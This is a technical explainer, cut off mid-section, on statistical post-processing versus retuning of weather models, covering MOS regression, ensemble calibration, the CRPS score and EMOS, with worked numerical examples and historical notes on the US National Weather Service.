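# Correcting a weather forecast or retraining the model behind it: MOS, EMOS, quantile regression and fine-tuning compared

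## Why weather models err at a given place, and the two ways to correct them

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) uses a computer to forecast the weather from the equations that govern the motion and physics of the atmosphere. A weather centre starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, steps the equations forward in time on a three-dimensional grid, and publishes the raw forecast, which gives temperature, wind, humidity and rain at each grid point up to about two weeks ahead. Most users want a forecast for one place, such as the temperature on a runway or the wind at a turbine, and there the raw forecast often repeats the same kinds of error. Forecasters can correct these errors in two ways. The first is post-processing, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a statistical correction to its output. Its oldest widely used form, the regression equations of the US National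 Weather Service, dates from the early 1970s. The second is to use data to change the model itself, which is usually called tuning for a model built on physical equations and fine-tuning for a neural network.

### What a grid cell leaves out

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a global weather model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its grid points are about 9 km apart, which is fine enough to represent a storm several hundred kilometres across but far too coarse for a single cloud or a wooded slope. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) lists radiation, turbulence, convection, clouds and the drag of small hills among the processes that often act at scales smaller than the grid but strongly affect the large-scale flow. The model estimates the net effect of each process from grid-cell averages, using a formula called a parametrization.

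These formulas contain the adjustable parameters of an NWP model, which are numbers that the equations of motion do not determine. One constant sets how strongly unresolved hills slow the wind. Detailed simulations of turbulence gave it a value of 12, but ECMWF chose 35 after extensive testing. A table assigns each type of vegetation a "roughness length", which helps determine how much momentum and heat pass between the ground and the air.

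ECMWF advises its users to read the value at a grid point as an average over a box and a span of time, not as the weather at that exact spot. The difference can be large in mountains, because the model smooths the terrain and may leave out narrow valleys altogether. ECMWF gives the example of Vevey, on the shore of Lake Geneva, where the nearest land grid point is 281 m above the town. At the summit of Teide, in Tenerife, the model's terrain is 1,408 m too low.

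ECMWF adjusts temperatures for such height differences at a fixed rate, 5.5 K per kilometre in these examples, or about 1.5 K at Vevey and nearly 8 K on Teide. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.) The adjustment assumes that air gets colder with height, so it has the wrong sign when cold air collects in a valley beneath warmer air, as may happen on a still winter night. In *UEF Feedback session*, a report on a survey of ECMWF's forecast users, Hewson (2026) gives the standard rate as 6.5 K of cooling per kilometre and says that warming of 100 K per kilometre is quite possible in such conditions. One respondent reported winter temperature forecasts as much as 15–20 °C too warm, but often blamed too much low cloud in the model.

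Temperature forecasts can also err on coasts, even where the ground is flat. ECMWF's *Selection of grid points for meteograms and vertical profiles* describes two of its products that gave different temperatures for the English seaside town of Bournemouth at noon on 25 August 2025. One used the nearest land point and gave 22 °C, while the other used a sea point closer to the town and gave 19 °C. Wind is sensitive to even smaller features. *WIND-Bench* (2026) compared station readings across the contiguous United States with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, an American model with a 3 km grid, and found that both rugged terrain and tree cover affect the accuracy of its wind forecasts. The model gives each grid cell a single wind speed, even if the cell contains both a mast behind a row of trees and another in the next open field.

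Meteorologists call the difference between the average over a grid box and a reading at one point in it the representativeness error. Nobody can observe the true box average, but Schmederer, Sandu and colleagues, in *Use of super-site observations to evaluate near-surface temperature forecasts*, estimated it for central Europe by averaging the stations inside boxes of 20 by 20 km. The error was generally larger at night than by day. It was smallest in winter, apparently because stronger winds even out local temperature contrasts. The paper treats this error as the least one can expect from a model at that resolution. That minimum applies to the raw forecast. If a station is always 2 K colder than its surroundings, a correction fitted to that station can subtract the 2 K and bring the error below the minimum.

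### Bias, scatter and an ensemble that is too narrow

If a model's forecasts for a town are too warm by 3, 1 and 2 degrees on three nights, the average error, or bias, is 2 degrees. This is the systematic part of the error. Subtracting it from each forecast leaves errors of +1, −1 and 0, the random part, which no constant correction can remove. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors.

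Whether a forecast error looks systematic depends on how finely one sorts the cases. Schmederer and colleagues report that in the summer of 2017, ECMWF's night-time minimum temperatures were typically 1–2 K too high and its daytime maxima 1–2 K too low. Crude terrain error does not explain this pattern, because they had left out stations whose real height differed from the model's by more than 100 m. The two errors largely cancel when averaged over the whole day, so a single constant correction would do almost nothing, but separate constants for night and day would correct much of the error. Richer statistical methods are useful partly because they find such regularities in what first looks like scatter.

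Some forecast error is random, and no method can remove it. If a model brings a front in six hours late one week, but its fronts arrive early about as often as late, past data give no rule for correcting the timing. To estimate the uncertainty from such errors, weather centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states and often slightly different versions of the model. The spread of these forecasts is meant to show how uncertain the forecast is, but it can be wrong too.

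A simple check on an ensemble is to count how often the observation falls within its range. Twenty members, ranked from lowest to highest, leave 21 slots for the observation: 19 between neighbouring members, one below them all and one above. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, each slot is equally likely, so the observation should fall within the range on 19 days in 21, or about 90.5 per cent. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid based on ensemble model output* (2015) applied this test to a German ensemble and wind readings from 286 stations, and found that observations fell within the range slightly less often than this. A shortfall can mean that the members are too close together, which is called underdispersion, but a bias will also push observations out of the range.

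Underdispersion needs a separate correction, because subtracting a bias shifts every member by the same amount and doesn't change the ensemble's spread. Gneiting (2014), in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, adds that replacing each member with the average outcome associated with it must produce an ensemble that is too narrow, because the average omits the scatter of outcomes around it.

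An ensemble's raw spread can be accurate even when its forecasts are biased. Schmederer and colleagues sorted one summer's four-day temperature forecasts for Falkenberg, a German observatory, into five classes by ensemble variance and compared the variance in each class with the squared error of the forecasts. After they removed the bias and allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the two matched almost perfectly.

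### AI weather models

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid and returns the state some hours later, without solving the equations of motion. Its parameters are the network's weights, usually many millions of them, and training adjusts them until the output resembles past weather.

"Past weather" here mostly means analyses. An analysis is a gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, which a weather centre makes by combining observations with a short NWP forecast. Ordinary NWP forecasts also start from an analysis. A reanalysis is a long archive of analyses made with one fixed system, so that software updates do not appear as changes in the weather. The most common training set is ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

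Developers often train a network in stages. ECMWF's network, the AIFS, first learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a second stage, in which the network runs on its own output for up to twelve steps, or 72 hours, using data from 2016 to 2022. This trains it on its own errors, and on years with better observations and a climate closer to today's. Developers may also switch to a different source of data. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI models over the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF trained the AIFS on ERA5 for 1979–2018 and then fine-tuned it on the analyses its forecasters use day to day.

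The switch matters because a network trained on ERA5 receives inputs unlike its training data when it starts a forecast from the operational analysis. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents a version of the AIFS for forecasts several weeks ahead, ERA5 comes from an older version of the IFS at a resolution of about 31 km, while the current operational analysis comes from the newest version at about 9 km.

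The AIFS has run operationally alongside the IFS since 25 February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found it more accurate for the vast majority of variables and lead times. Its forecasts can still err at a given place. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's latest weather model, points out that a network trained only on analyses inherits their biases, including known ones in surface temperature and rainfall. Even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would give a town in a valley the temperature of the 31 km grid cell around it.

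### Two places to intervene

Let x be the starting state, f the model and θ (theta) its parameters, so the raw forecast is f_θ(x). The parameters are numbers such as the drag constant and the roughness lengths in an NWP model, and the weights in an AI model.

Post-processing adds a second function g with parameters φ (phi), and the corrected forecast is g_φ(f_θ(x)). To fit g, one chooses the φ that makes corrected past forecasts agree best with the observations that followed, leaving θ unchanged. The simplest useful g subtracts the bias, and more elaborate ones also use the station's height, the season or the spread of the ensemble. Tuning replaces θ with θ′, so the forecast becomes f_θ′(x). A new output layer on a frozen backbone (the main part of an AI model, with its weights held fixed) lies between the two, because it leaves the existing θ unchanged but uses the network's internal state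 as well as its finished forecast.

A correction g uses only the model's output, so it cannot recover information that f has lost. But φ can differ from one station to the next, so a fix for one valley does not worsen the forecast for the valley beside it. θ is shared, so changing it affects the forecast at every time step and wherever the parameter applies. This can reduce errors at their source, but it can also make the forecast worse a thousand kilometres away.

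Schmederer and colleagues met this problem when they adjusted skin layer conductivity, which controls how readily heat passes between vegetation and soil. The overly warm night-time forecasts at Falkenberg suggested that the model's value was too high, so they cut it from 10 to 5 watts per square metre per kelvin for the two most common vegetation types in the area. The temperature bias fell by almost half at Falkenberg and nearly vanished at Cabauw, a Dutch observatory. Night-time forecasts also improved for eastern Europe, but those for Germany and the Iberian Peninsula became mostly too cold, and there was no improvement over Europe as a whole. Correcting each station separately would have avoided this trade-off, but it would not have fixed how the model represents the soil.

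Forecasters lean towards changing the model. When ECMWF asked in a survey how best to improve forecasts of extreme temperature, 19 respondents put better physics first, 9 chose further development of machine-learning models and 4 chose direct post-processing. Yet half of the respondents already adjust the raw output when extreme heat threatens, and one from Finland commented, "Maybe physics is not the way to improve 2m temperature". ECMWF also upgrades the IFS roughly once a year, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*, and each upgrade changes f, while existing corrections were fitted to the previous version.

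### Scoring the result

The simplest score for a forecast that gives a single number is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. For the three warm nights above, it is 2 degrees before the bias correction and about 0.7 after it. Some studies instead report the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

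A forecast that gives probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as it implies. For example, rain should fall on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. In Gneiting's more general definition, the observations can be regarded as draws from the forecast distributions. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster in a stable climate could achieve it by issuing the long-term average frequency every day, which would be of little use. Gneiting's goal is therefore the sharpest, or most concentrated, forecast distribution that is still calibrated.

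The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both qualities in one number. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and let y be the observation. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z − y)]² dz,

where H(z − y) is 0 for values of z below the observation and 1 from the observation upwards. Lower is better, and the units are those of the variable. For an ensemble the integral reduces to simple arithmetic: the average distance from the members to the observation, minus half the average distance between members, counting every ordered pair and each member's pairing with itself.

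If an ensemble has two members, 2 and 4, and the observation is 5, the members' distances to the observation are 3 and 1, which average 2. The four ordered pairs of members have distances 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1, and half of that is 0.5. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

In the example, moving both members up by 2, to 4 and 6, lowers the score to 0.5. Keeping the original average of 3 but spreading the members out to 1 and 5 lowers it to 1.0, because the wider spread better matched the forecast's error that day. With a single member, the second term disappears and the CRPS is just the absolute error, so a single forecast and an ensemble can be compared on the same scale. Some studies use a variant that leaves out each member's pairing with itself, to avoid penalising small ensembles. Under that variant, the original example scores 1.0. Scores from different papers are comparable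 only if the papers use the same formula.

Whether a correction adjusts the forecast or retrains the model, it helps to ask how much error it removed and against which baseline, how much data it needed, and whether a person can see what it corrected.

How much a correction appears to improve a forecast can depend a good deal on the baseline. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, gives root-mean-square errors for one-day temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw forecast had an error of 5.36 K, which the National Weather Service's regression equations reduced by 57 per cent, to 2.29 K. A much simpler regression, with one predictor and coefficients that it updated as new readings came in, had an error of 3.07 K, so the full equations improved on it by 25 per cent. The full equations also needed several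 years of past forecasts, while the simpler regression settled within days.

A forecaster can see what Kalnay's one-predictor regression corrected by reading its coefficients, but nobody can do that with millions of network weights. A physical parameter is also readable, but it can mislead. Schmederer and colleagues suspect that part of the night-time warmth arises because low vegetation dies in dry summers, while the model still treats it as alive and insulating the soil. If so, lowering the conductivity in those places would reduce the error only by compensating for the mistake in the vegetation.

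## Model Output Statistics at the US National Weather Service

The National Weather Service equations that more than halved the error at Kalnay's eight stations came from Model Output Statistics, or MOS. A MOS equation is a regression that estimates a quantity observed at a station (the predictand), such as the day's maximum temperature, from several variables in a model's forecast (the predictors). An earlier method, perfect prog, also used regression but fitted it to observations alone. MOS fits it to the model's own past forecasts, and most of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from that choice.

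### From perfect prog to MOS

"Prog" is short for "prognostic", meaning a forecast map. Glahn's *Operational NWP Postprocessing* traces the method to a 1948 study by William Klein of the US Weather Bureau, some years before computers forecast the weather. Klein related five-day winter precipitation in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the air flow about 3 km up over the same five days. When Klein tested the relation on new cases with observed maps, it gave the right class of precipitation about two-thirds of the time. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time, less often than the official forecaster. Klein concluded that the method would show its value once the forecast maps improved.

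Perfect prog therefore treats the forecast as if it were perfect. The developer can use decades of observations, needs no archive of old forecasts, and can keep the same equation when the model changes. But the equation passes on any errors in the forecast. If a town is on average 2 °C colder than the air observed a few hundred metres above it, and a model forecasts that air 3 °C too warm, perfect prog subtracts 2 °C and its forecast for the town is still 3 °C too warm. A regression on the model's own forecasts subtracts the average difference between the forecast air and the town, which is 5 °C, and so removes the whole error.

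MOS and perfect prog also differ in how they treat lead time. In a regression with one predictor, the best-fitting slope is r × s_y / s_x, where r is the correlation between predictor and predictand, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. As lead time grows, the model's forecasts become less accurate, r falls towards zero, and the MOS forecast settles towards the station's average. Kalnay counts this as an advantage of MOS. A perfect-prog slope is fitted to pairs of observations, so it is the same at one day as at eight, and the method still predicts large swings in temperature for next week when the model's forecast has no skill.

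By the mid-1960s, Klein's colleagues were feeding computer forecasts into perfect-prog equations. Glahn recalls that the results were useful but that the relations did not hold well for forecasts, and that the obvious remedy was to regress on the forecasts themselves. This required a long run of forecasts from one model, but the models were changing rapidly and senior managers had no interest in building an archive.

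Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry presented the new method at a conference in 1968. In *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, Dallavalle quotes their argument that it "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model". They also stated its main condition, that the model must change little between the forecasts used for fitting and those being corrected. An upgrade such as ECMWF's in May 2026 therefore matters to anyone with fitted corrections. In February 1969 their laboratory issued its first regular MOS product, the probability of precipitation in the eastern United States. In January 1972 a nationwide version replaced a product based on forecasters' judgement, and that December Glahn and Lowry published the paper that defined MOS.

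NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists several things that MOS does not correct, including errors tied to a particular weather pattern, events that arise from small-scale features, and the effects of unusual climatic conditions. Each MOS equation applies to every kind of weather in its season. Neilley and Hanson, in *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?*, give the example of a model that is too cold on cloudy days and too warm on sunny ones. Regression can correct both errors only if one of its predictors separates cloudy days from sunny ones.

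### Building an equation

The developer first defines the predictand exactly. Antolik (2012), in *Model Output Statistics (MOS)*, gives the National Weather Service's definitions: the daytime maximum is the highest temperature between 7 am and 7 pm local standard time, and precipitation means at least 0.01 inches in the gauge. The candidate predictors come from the model's forecast, from recent readings at the station, and from geography and climate. The equation then has the form

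Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ,

where Y is the estimate of the predictand, the X's are the predictors and the a's are the coefficients. The computer chooses the coefficients that make the average squared error over the past cases as small as possible.

It also chooses the predictors, by a procedure called forward screening. The program tries each candidate alone and keeps the one that explains the most variance in the observations. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining candidate explains the most additional variance, until the equation reaches a set number of terms or no candidate adds more than a set minimum. Dallavalle reports that Glahn and Lowry settled on 10 predictors for maximum temperature. By 2012, equations for visibility could have up to 20.

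The limit matters because a regression with many predictors and few cases will fit chance patterns in the data. Kalnay advises having far more cases than predictors and testing the equation on cases left out of the fit, for instance by holding back a tenth of the data at a time. Screening adds another risk, since the best of 100 candidate predictors may rank first by chance. The meteorologist Robert Miller, who brought screening into weather forecasting in 1958, used a stricter significance test when there were more candidates. Glahn considers this an improvement but notes that it ignored the tendency of one day's weather to resemble the next.

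The equation is linear, but its predictors can be nonlinear functions of the forecast variables. Antolik shows a regression for Peoria, Illinois, that estimates the chance of frozen precipitation from the forecast temperature about 1.5 km up. A straight line explained 61 per cent of the variance. Transforming the temperature with an S-shaped curve, so that a degree near the freezing threshold changed the estimate more than a degree far from it, raised the share to 72 per cent. Predictors can also represent the time of year. Glahn and Lowry's first temperature equations gave forecasts that were too warm in some months and too cold in others, and adding yearly sine and cosine waves as predictors removed most of this bias.

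A linear equation cannot represent the fact that a wind direction of 350° is only 20° from one of 10°, so the developers fitted the west–east and south–north wind components separately. They gave wind speed its own equation because tests showed that speeds calculated from the two forecast components were too low on average. This happens because a regression forecasts averages. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the south, each component averages 5 m/s, and together they give a speed of only 7.1 m/s.

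The developers usually fit separate equations for each lead time and for the warm and cool halves of the year. Where the data allow, they also fit separate equations for each station. Antolik shows why station equations are useful, using the thickness of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, between the 1,000 and 850 millibar pressure levels. The layer expands as it warms, so its thickness measures its temperature. In January 1994 the forecast thickness explained 93.1 per cent of the variance in daily maximum temperature at Columbus, Ohio, but only 26.8 per cent at Quillayute, near the Pacific coast of Washington State.

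Every such split leaves fewer cases for each equation. Glahn and Lowry considered about 200 cases per station enough for wind, but rare events need far more days. Antolik's equation for an inch or more of rain in 12 hours at Quillayute had one cool season of data, with few such events, and explained only 14.2 per cent of the variance. Developers usually solve this problem by pooling stations. They combine a region's records, fit one equation, and apply it at each station with that station's own predictor values. They did this for low cloud ceilings in the early 1970s, and for rain in the first MOS equations. A pooled equation cannot adapt to one valley or one badly placed thermometer. Glahn, Gilbert and colleagues say in *The Gridding of MOS* that pooling suits rare events but generally gives less accurate temperature forecasts than single-station equations.

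### A worked regression

Suppose that on four days a model forecasts 0, 4, 8 and 12 °C for a town, and the town records −3, 2, 5 and 11 °C. The forecasts average 6 and the observations 3.75. To find the slope, multiply each forecast's distance from its average by the matching observation's distance from its own average and add up the products, which gives 90. Then divide by the sum of the squared forecast distances, which is 80. The slope is 1.125. The line must pass through the two averages, so the constant is 3.75 − 1.125 × 6 = −3, and

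observed = −3 + 1.125 × forecast.

A new forecast of 2 °C becomes −3 + 2.25 = −0.75 °C.

On the four days, the raw forecasts have a root-mean-square error of 2.4 °C. Subtracting the average bias of 2.25 °C reduces it to 0.83 °C, and the regression, which also fits a slope, reduces it to 0.61 °C. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing the bias. The coefficients come from these same four days, so the error on new days would probably be larger.

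With one predictor, the constant is the town's typical temperature when the model forecasts 0 °C, here −3 °C. The slope is how much the town warms for each degree of warming in the forecast, here 1.125 °C. A slope above 1 means that the town's temperature varies more than the forecast. The correction therefore shrinks from −3 °C at a forecast of 0 °C to −1.5 °C at 12 °C, as might happen in a valley that collects cold air on the coldest days. It would reach zero at 24 °C, but there are no data that far out to support the line.

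Not every coefficient has a meaning by itself. The equation for Columbus is

maximum temperature (°F) = −352 + 0.3 × thickness in metres.

The −352 is the value at a thickness of zero, which never occurs. The 0.3 means that a layer 10 m thicker goes with a day 3 °F warmer. A forecast thickness of 1,300 m gives 38 °F, or about 3 °C.

Reading becomes much harder when predictors rise and fall together. Suppose the town's equation could also use the forecast temperature a few hundred metres up, and that this was always exactly 5 °C below the forecast at the ground. Call the ground forecast G and the upper one U. Then these two equations give identical results:

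observed = 2 + 0.125 × G + U

observed = −8 + 2.125 × G − U

Both equations turn a ground forecast of 2 °C into −0.75 °C, but a reader would conclude from the first that warm air aloft goes with a warm town, and from the second the opposite. Real predictors are never correlated so exactly, but many, such as temperatures at neighbouring levels, come close. How the regression divides the weight between them then depends on chance details of the sample. Forward screening helps by leaving out candidates that add little, but it can keep the ground temperature at one station and the upper one at the next, even when the two places don't differ physically. A meteorologist can always see what a MOS equation does to a given forecast, but can learn little about why the model errs from the separate coefficients of 10 or 20 related predictors.

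### Quantities the model does not forecast

MOS needs only observations of the predictand and forecasts of related variables, so it can predict quantities that the weather model does not forecast. Subtracting a bias cannot do this, because it needs a forecast of the same quantity to correct. This ability was essential at first, because the earliest computer models forecast pressure patterns, winds and perhaps moisture, but not the temperature at the ground. It remained useful for visibility and the probability of thunderstorms, which Kalnay lists as quantities that the models do not supply.

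To forecast a probability, the developers record the predictand as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of such numbers is a frequency: if it rained on 3 of 10 similar days, the average is 0.3. A regression on the zeros and ones therefore estimates the probability, even though the model ran only once. Antolik's example for rain at Columbus is

probability = −0.234 + 0.007 × humidity + 0.478 × B,

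where humidity is the forecast average relative humidity through the lower half of the atmosphere, in per cent, and B is 1 if that humidity is at least 70 per cent and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 60 per cent humidity gives a 19 per cent chance of rain, and 80 per cent humidity gives 80 per cent. The equation also shows a flaw of the method, because at 30 per cent humidity the probability comes out slightly below zero.

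For thunderstorms, the developers divide the country into grid boxes and count a storm in any box that lightning strikes at least once within a set period. The forecast probability has to be read with the box size in mind, because a box 40 km across contains four boxes 20 km across and is at least as likely to be struck as any one of them. Snowfall equations use measurements from a network of cooperative observers. In both cases, the available observations limit what MOS can forecast and where it can forecast it.

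The MOS bulletin for Lancaster, Pennsylvania, on 29 November 2004 shows the range this allowed. For the morning of 1 December, two days ahead, it forecast mist, gave a 94 per cent chance of precipitation in the six hours to 7 am, and listed categories for visibility and cloud-base height. It also had rows for thunderstorms, freezing rain and snow. Antolik describes MOS probabilities as reliable even for fairly rare events, such as more than a quarter of an inch of precipitation in 12 hours, which has an average frequency of about 5 per cent.

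### How much MOS improved forecasts

The earliest MOS results were better for rain and wind than for temperature. The rain probabilities did well enough to replace the forecasters' own within three years, and the wind forecasts compared well with those that forecasters wrote for airports. *The use of model output statistics (MOS) to estimate daily maximum temperatures* (Annett, Glahn and Lowry, 1972) describes equations that drew on two models. Tests of MOS maximum temperatures ran at a small sample of stations from April 1969 to September 1971. According to Dallavalle, MOS was only about as accurate as the existing perfect-prog forecasts and less accurate than the official ones. Some bias remained even with seasonal terms in the equations, and Glahn and Lowry suspected that changes to the model during the sample period had caused it. Perfect prog did not have that problem, which may be why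 MOS gained so little from its better design.

In Kalnay's figures for 1997, later MOS clearly improved on raw model output. In a longer record of maximum temperature errors, from 1970 to 1999, human forecasters' two-day forecasts had by the end become as good as their one-day forecasts were in the 1970s, and they were still better than MOS. Kalnay attributes most of the long-term improvement to better models and starting data, not to the statistics.

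If models keep improving, regression may have less left to correct. Neilley and Hanson, who worked at a commercial forecasting company, tested this with forecasts from the US global model for 80 large American cities. They fitted their corrections on 100 days starting in January 2003 and tested them on about 50 later days. One correction subtracted the average bias. Another also ran a regression on the model's errors, choosing from about 35 predictors for each quantity. For temperature, they also tested an ordinary MOS-style regression. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, using the least selective version of the regression on errors.

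| Forecast | Raw | Bias subtracted | Bias subtracted, plus regression on errors | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, days 1–8 (°C) | 2.96 | 2.76 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Temperature, day 2 (°C) | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.54 | 2.28 |
| Wind speed, days 1–8 (m/s) | 2.14 | 2.24 | 1.93 | not given |
| Probability of precipitation, days 1–8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | not given |

Over all eight days, regression made the temperature forecasts worse than no correction at all. When Neilley and Hanson accepted only regressions that had fitted the first 100 days very closely, the error fell back to about 2.77 °C, but only 12 per cent of cases then used a regression, and the rest used just the bias correction. For wind, by contrast, regression cut the error by about 10 per cent, while subtracting the bias slightly increased it. Neilley and Hanson concluded that simple corrections often do as well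 as regression or better, and suggested that good models leave few consistent errors for regression to correct.

The test is better evidence about short samples than about MOS. A hundred days is very little data for choosing among 35 predictors, and Kalnay's warning about overfitting applies here. The season also changed, since the equations were fitted to data from January to early April but tested on late spring. The National Weather Service normally uses several years of data and a separate equation for each half of the year. It also uses climate averages as predictors, which Neilley and Hanson left out. They expected that these predictors would have improved the regression considerably, but would also have damped the extreme events in the model's forecast.

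Their baseline was also stronger than Kalnay's. They had already adjusted the raw temperatures for the difference between the model's terrain and the station's true height, whereas Kalnay's raw forecasts were only interpolated from the model's grid. A simple height adjustment might therefore have achieved part of the large gain that Kalnay reports for MOS.

### From nine million equations to a blend of models

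MOS grew very large because each equation covers only a narrow set of forecasts. In 2012, MOS covered roughly 1,990 stations. One temperature equation per station for each season and every third hour from 6 to 84 hours ahead would come to more than 100,000 equations, for a single daily run of one model. Antolik put the whole system at 9 million equations, which produced 75 million forecasts a day. About 12 meteorologists developed and maintained it.

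By then forecasters wanted values on a fine grid as well as at stations. Applying regional equations at every grid point would have made temperature forecasts less accurate and left visible jumps at the borders between regions. Glahn and colleagues instead spread the station forecasts over a 5 km grid. Their program starts with the same average value at every grid point and corrects it towards the station forecasts in four passes, first using stations up to 185 km away and finally only those within 75 km. It allows for mountains by comparing the MOS forecasts for high and low stations in the same area to estimate how temperature changes with height.

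MOS is still in use in 2026, but its role is smaller. One of its two main versions used the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), a regional model, and the other uses the Global Forecast System (GFS). The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-73* (2025) said NAM MOS would have to end with the NAM, and advised its users to move to GFS MOS or to a newer product, the National Blend of Models. The National Weather Service's *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) then set the shutdown for the day the replacement regional model started. That day was 3 November 2026, according to NOAA, the service's parent agency.

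The National Blend combines forecasts from many models, corrects them and publishes the result on a grid and as station bulletins much like those of MOS. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 23, 2026* (2026) announced version 5.0, which added two AI models, ECMWF's AIFS and the American AIGFS, to the inputs for temperature, wind speed and precipitation. The blend still takes its cloud-ceiling and visibility forecasts for most of the country from a MOS system for aviation. MOS also remains a benchmark, and researchers compared AI models with it in 2026.

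For temperature and humidity, earlier versions of the blend subtracted an estimate of the bias, a decaying average of past errors that gave recent days the most weight. Version 5.0 replaced this with quantile mapping. If a forecast of 30 °C is higher than 90 per cent of a model's past forecasts, the method replaces it with the temperature that 90 per cent of past observations fell below. This involves no regression. It can correct warm and cold days by different amounts, and it lets the blend publish percentiles and the chance of passing a threshold. But basic quantile mapping compares only the overall distributions of forecasts and observations, without checking whether high forecasts came on hot days. A forecast with no skill would therefore keep its full range of highs and lows, whereas a MOS regression would pull it towards the average.

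## Ensemble Model Output Statistics in the Pacific Northwest

A MOS equation for temperature gives a single number. Forecasters can add a margin of error based on the equation's past mistakes, but that margin is as wide on a settled day as on a day when a storm may or may not arrive. An ensemble's spread changes from day to day and gives some indication of how large the forecast error will be. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, examined five-member ensemble forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. It found a correlation of 0.33 between the ensemble's variance and the squared error of its average forecast. When both quantities were averaged over the region for each day, the correlation rose to 0.52. But the ensemble was also too narrow, so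 its spread needed correcting before forecasters could use it as a margin of error.

A 2005 paper introduced Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS), a regression that corrects the average and the spread of an ensemble forecast together. It produces a probability distribution, from which a user can read the chance of passing any threshold. Statisticians often call the method nonhomogeneous regression because it lets the variance of the error differ from one forecast to the next.

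### The equations and their coefficients

Let X₁ to Xₘ be the forecasts of the ensemble's members and S² their variance. The EMOS forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with

mean = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₘXₘ

variance = c + d × S².

The mean is a MOS equation whose predictors are the ensemble members. The constant a removes bias, and the weights b set how much each member counts. EMOS adds the variance equation, in which c is the uncertainty that remains when all the members agree and d sets how much the distribution widens when they disagree. Neither c nor d may be negative. If the spread was unrelated to the error in the past cases, the fitted d is almost zero and the variance is nearly constant, as in an ordinary regression.

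The weights are harder to interpret. The University of Washington produced the ensemble by running one regional model five times with starting conditions from different sources. Three of the five sets came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). For a pressure forecast at Hope Airport, British Columbia, on 25 May 2000, the three NCEP-based members received weights of 0.38, −0.16 and 0.01. Taken literally, the −0.16 means that if this member's forecast rises by 10 millibars (mb) and the others don't change, the predicted pressure falls by 1.6 mb. The weights are hard to interpret because these three members were highly correlated with each other over the training period (0.93 to 0.97), and the same problem makes MOS coefficients hard to interpret.

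Gneiting and colleagues therefore tried a variant, EMOS+, that allows no negative weights. The program fits the equation, sets any negative weight to zero, recomputes the variance from the remaining members and fits again, repeating until no weight is negative. At Hope Airport, this kept the members based on Canadian and US Navy data but only one of the NCEP-based members, with a weight of 0.31. EMOS+ forecasts were as accurate as those of plain EMOS, and its zero weights are easy to interpret because they mark members that added nothing to the others. The university dropped one of the two rejected members that August. An accurate member can still get a low weight, because if it is nearly identical to another accurate member, a less accurate one with independent errors may add more to the forecast.

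Separate weights make sense only if each member keeps the same identity from one forecast to the next. ECMWF creates the 50 perturbed members of its ensemble with random disturbances, so today's member 7 has no particular connection to yesterday's. For such interchangeable members all the b's must be equal, so the predicted mean becomes a + b × the ensemble mean and EMOS has four coefficients. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses this form at each grid point. On the Washington ensemble, whose members were not interchangeable, equal weights made the scores up to 7 per cent worse.

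### A worked forecast

Suppose that five interchangeable members forecast 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 °C. Their mean is 5.4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 5.2, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 1.3. (Some papers divide by the number of members, here 5, which only rescales d.) If past data gave a = 1.0, b = 0.9, c = 0.8 and d = 1.4, then

mean = 1.0 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86 °C

variance = 0.8 + 1.4 × 1.3 = 2.62,

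and the standard deviation is the square root of 2.62, or 1.62 °C. A temperature of 8 °C lies 2.14 °C above the mean, which is 1.32 standard deviations. A normal distribution has about 9 per cent of its probability beyond that point, so EMOS gives a 9 per cent chance of exceeding 8 °C. No raw member is that warm, so the raw ensemble gives a chance of zero.

On another day the members forecast 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 °C. Their mean is again 5.4, but their variance is only 0.3. The EMOS variance falls to 1.22 and the chance of exceeding 8 °C to about 3 per cent. A regression with a constant margin would give the same probability on both days.

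### Fitting by minimum CRPS

Least squares can fit the mean but not the variance, because the squared error of a forecast does not depend on its spread. Gneiting and colleagues instead chose the coefficients that gave the lowest average CRPS over the training cases. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral in the CRPS has an exact solution:

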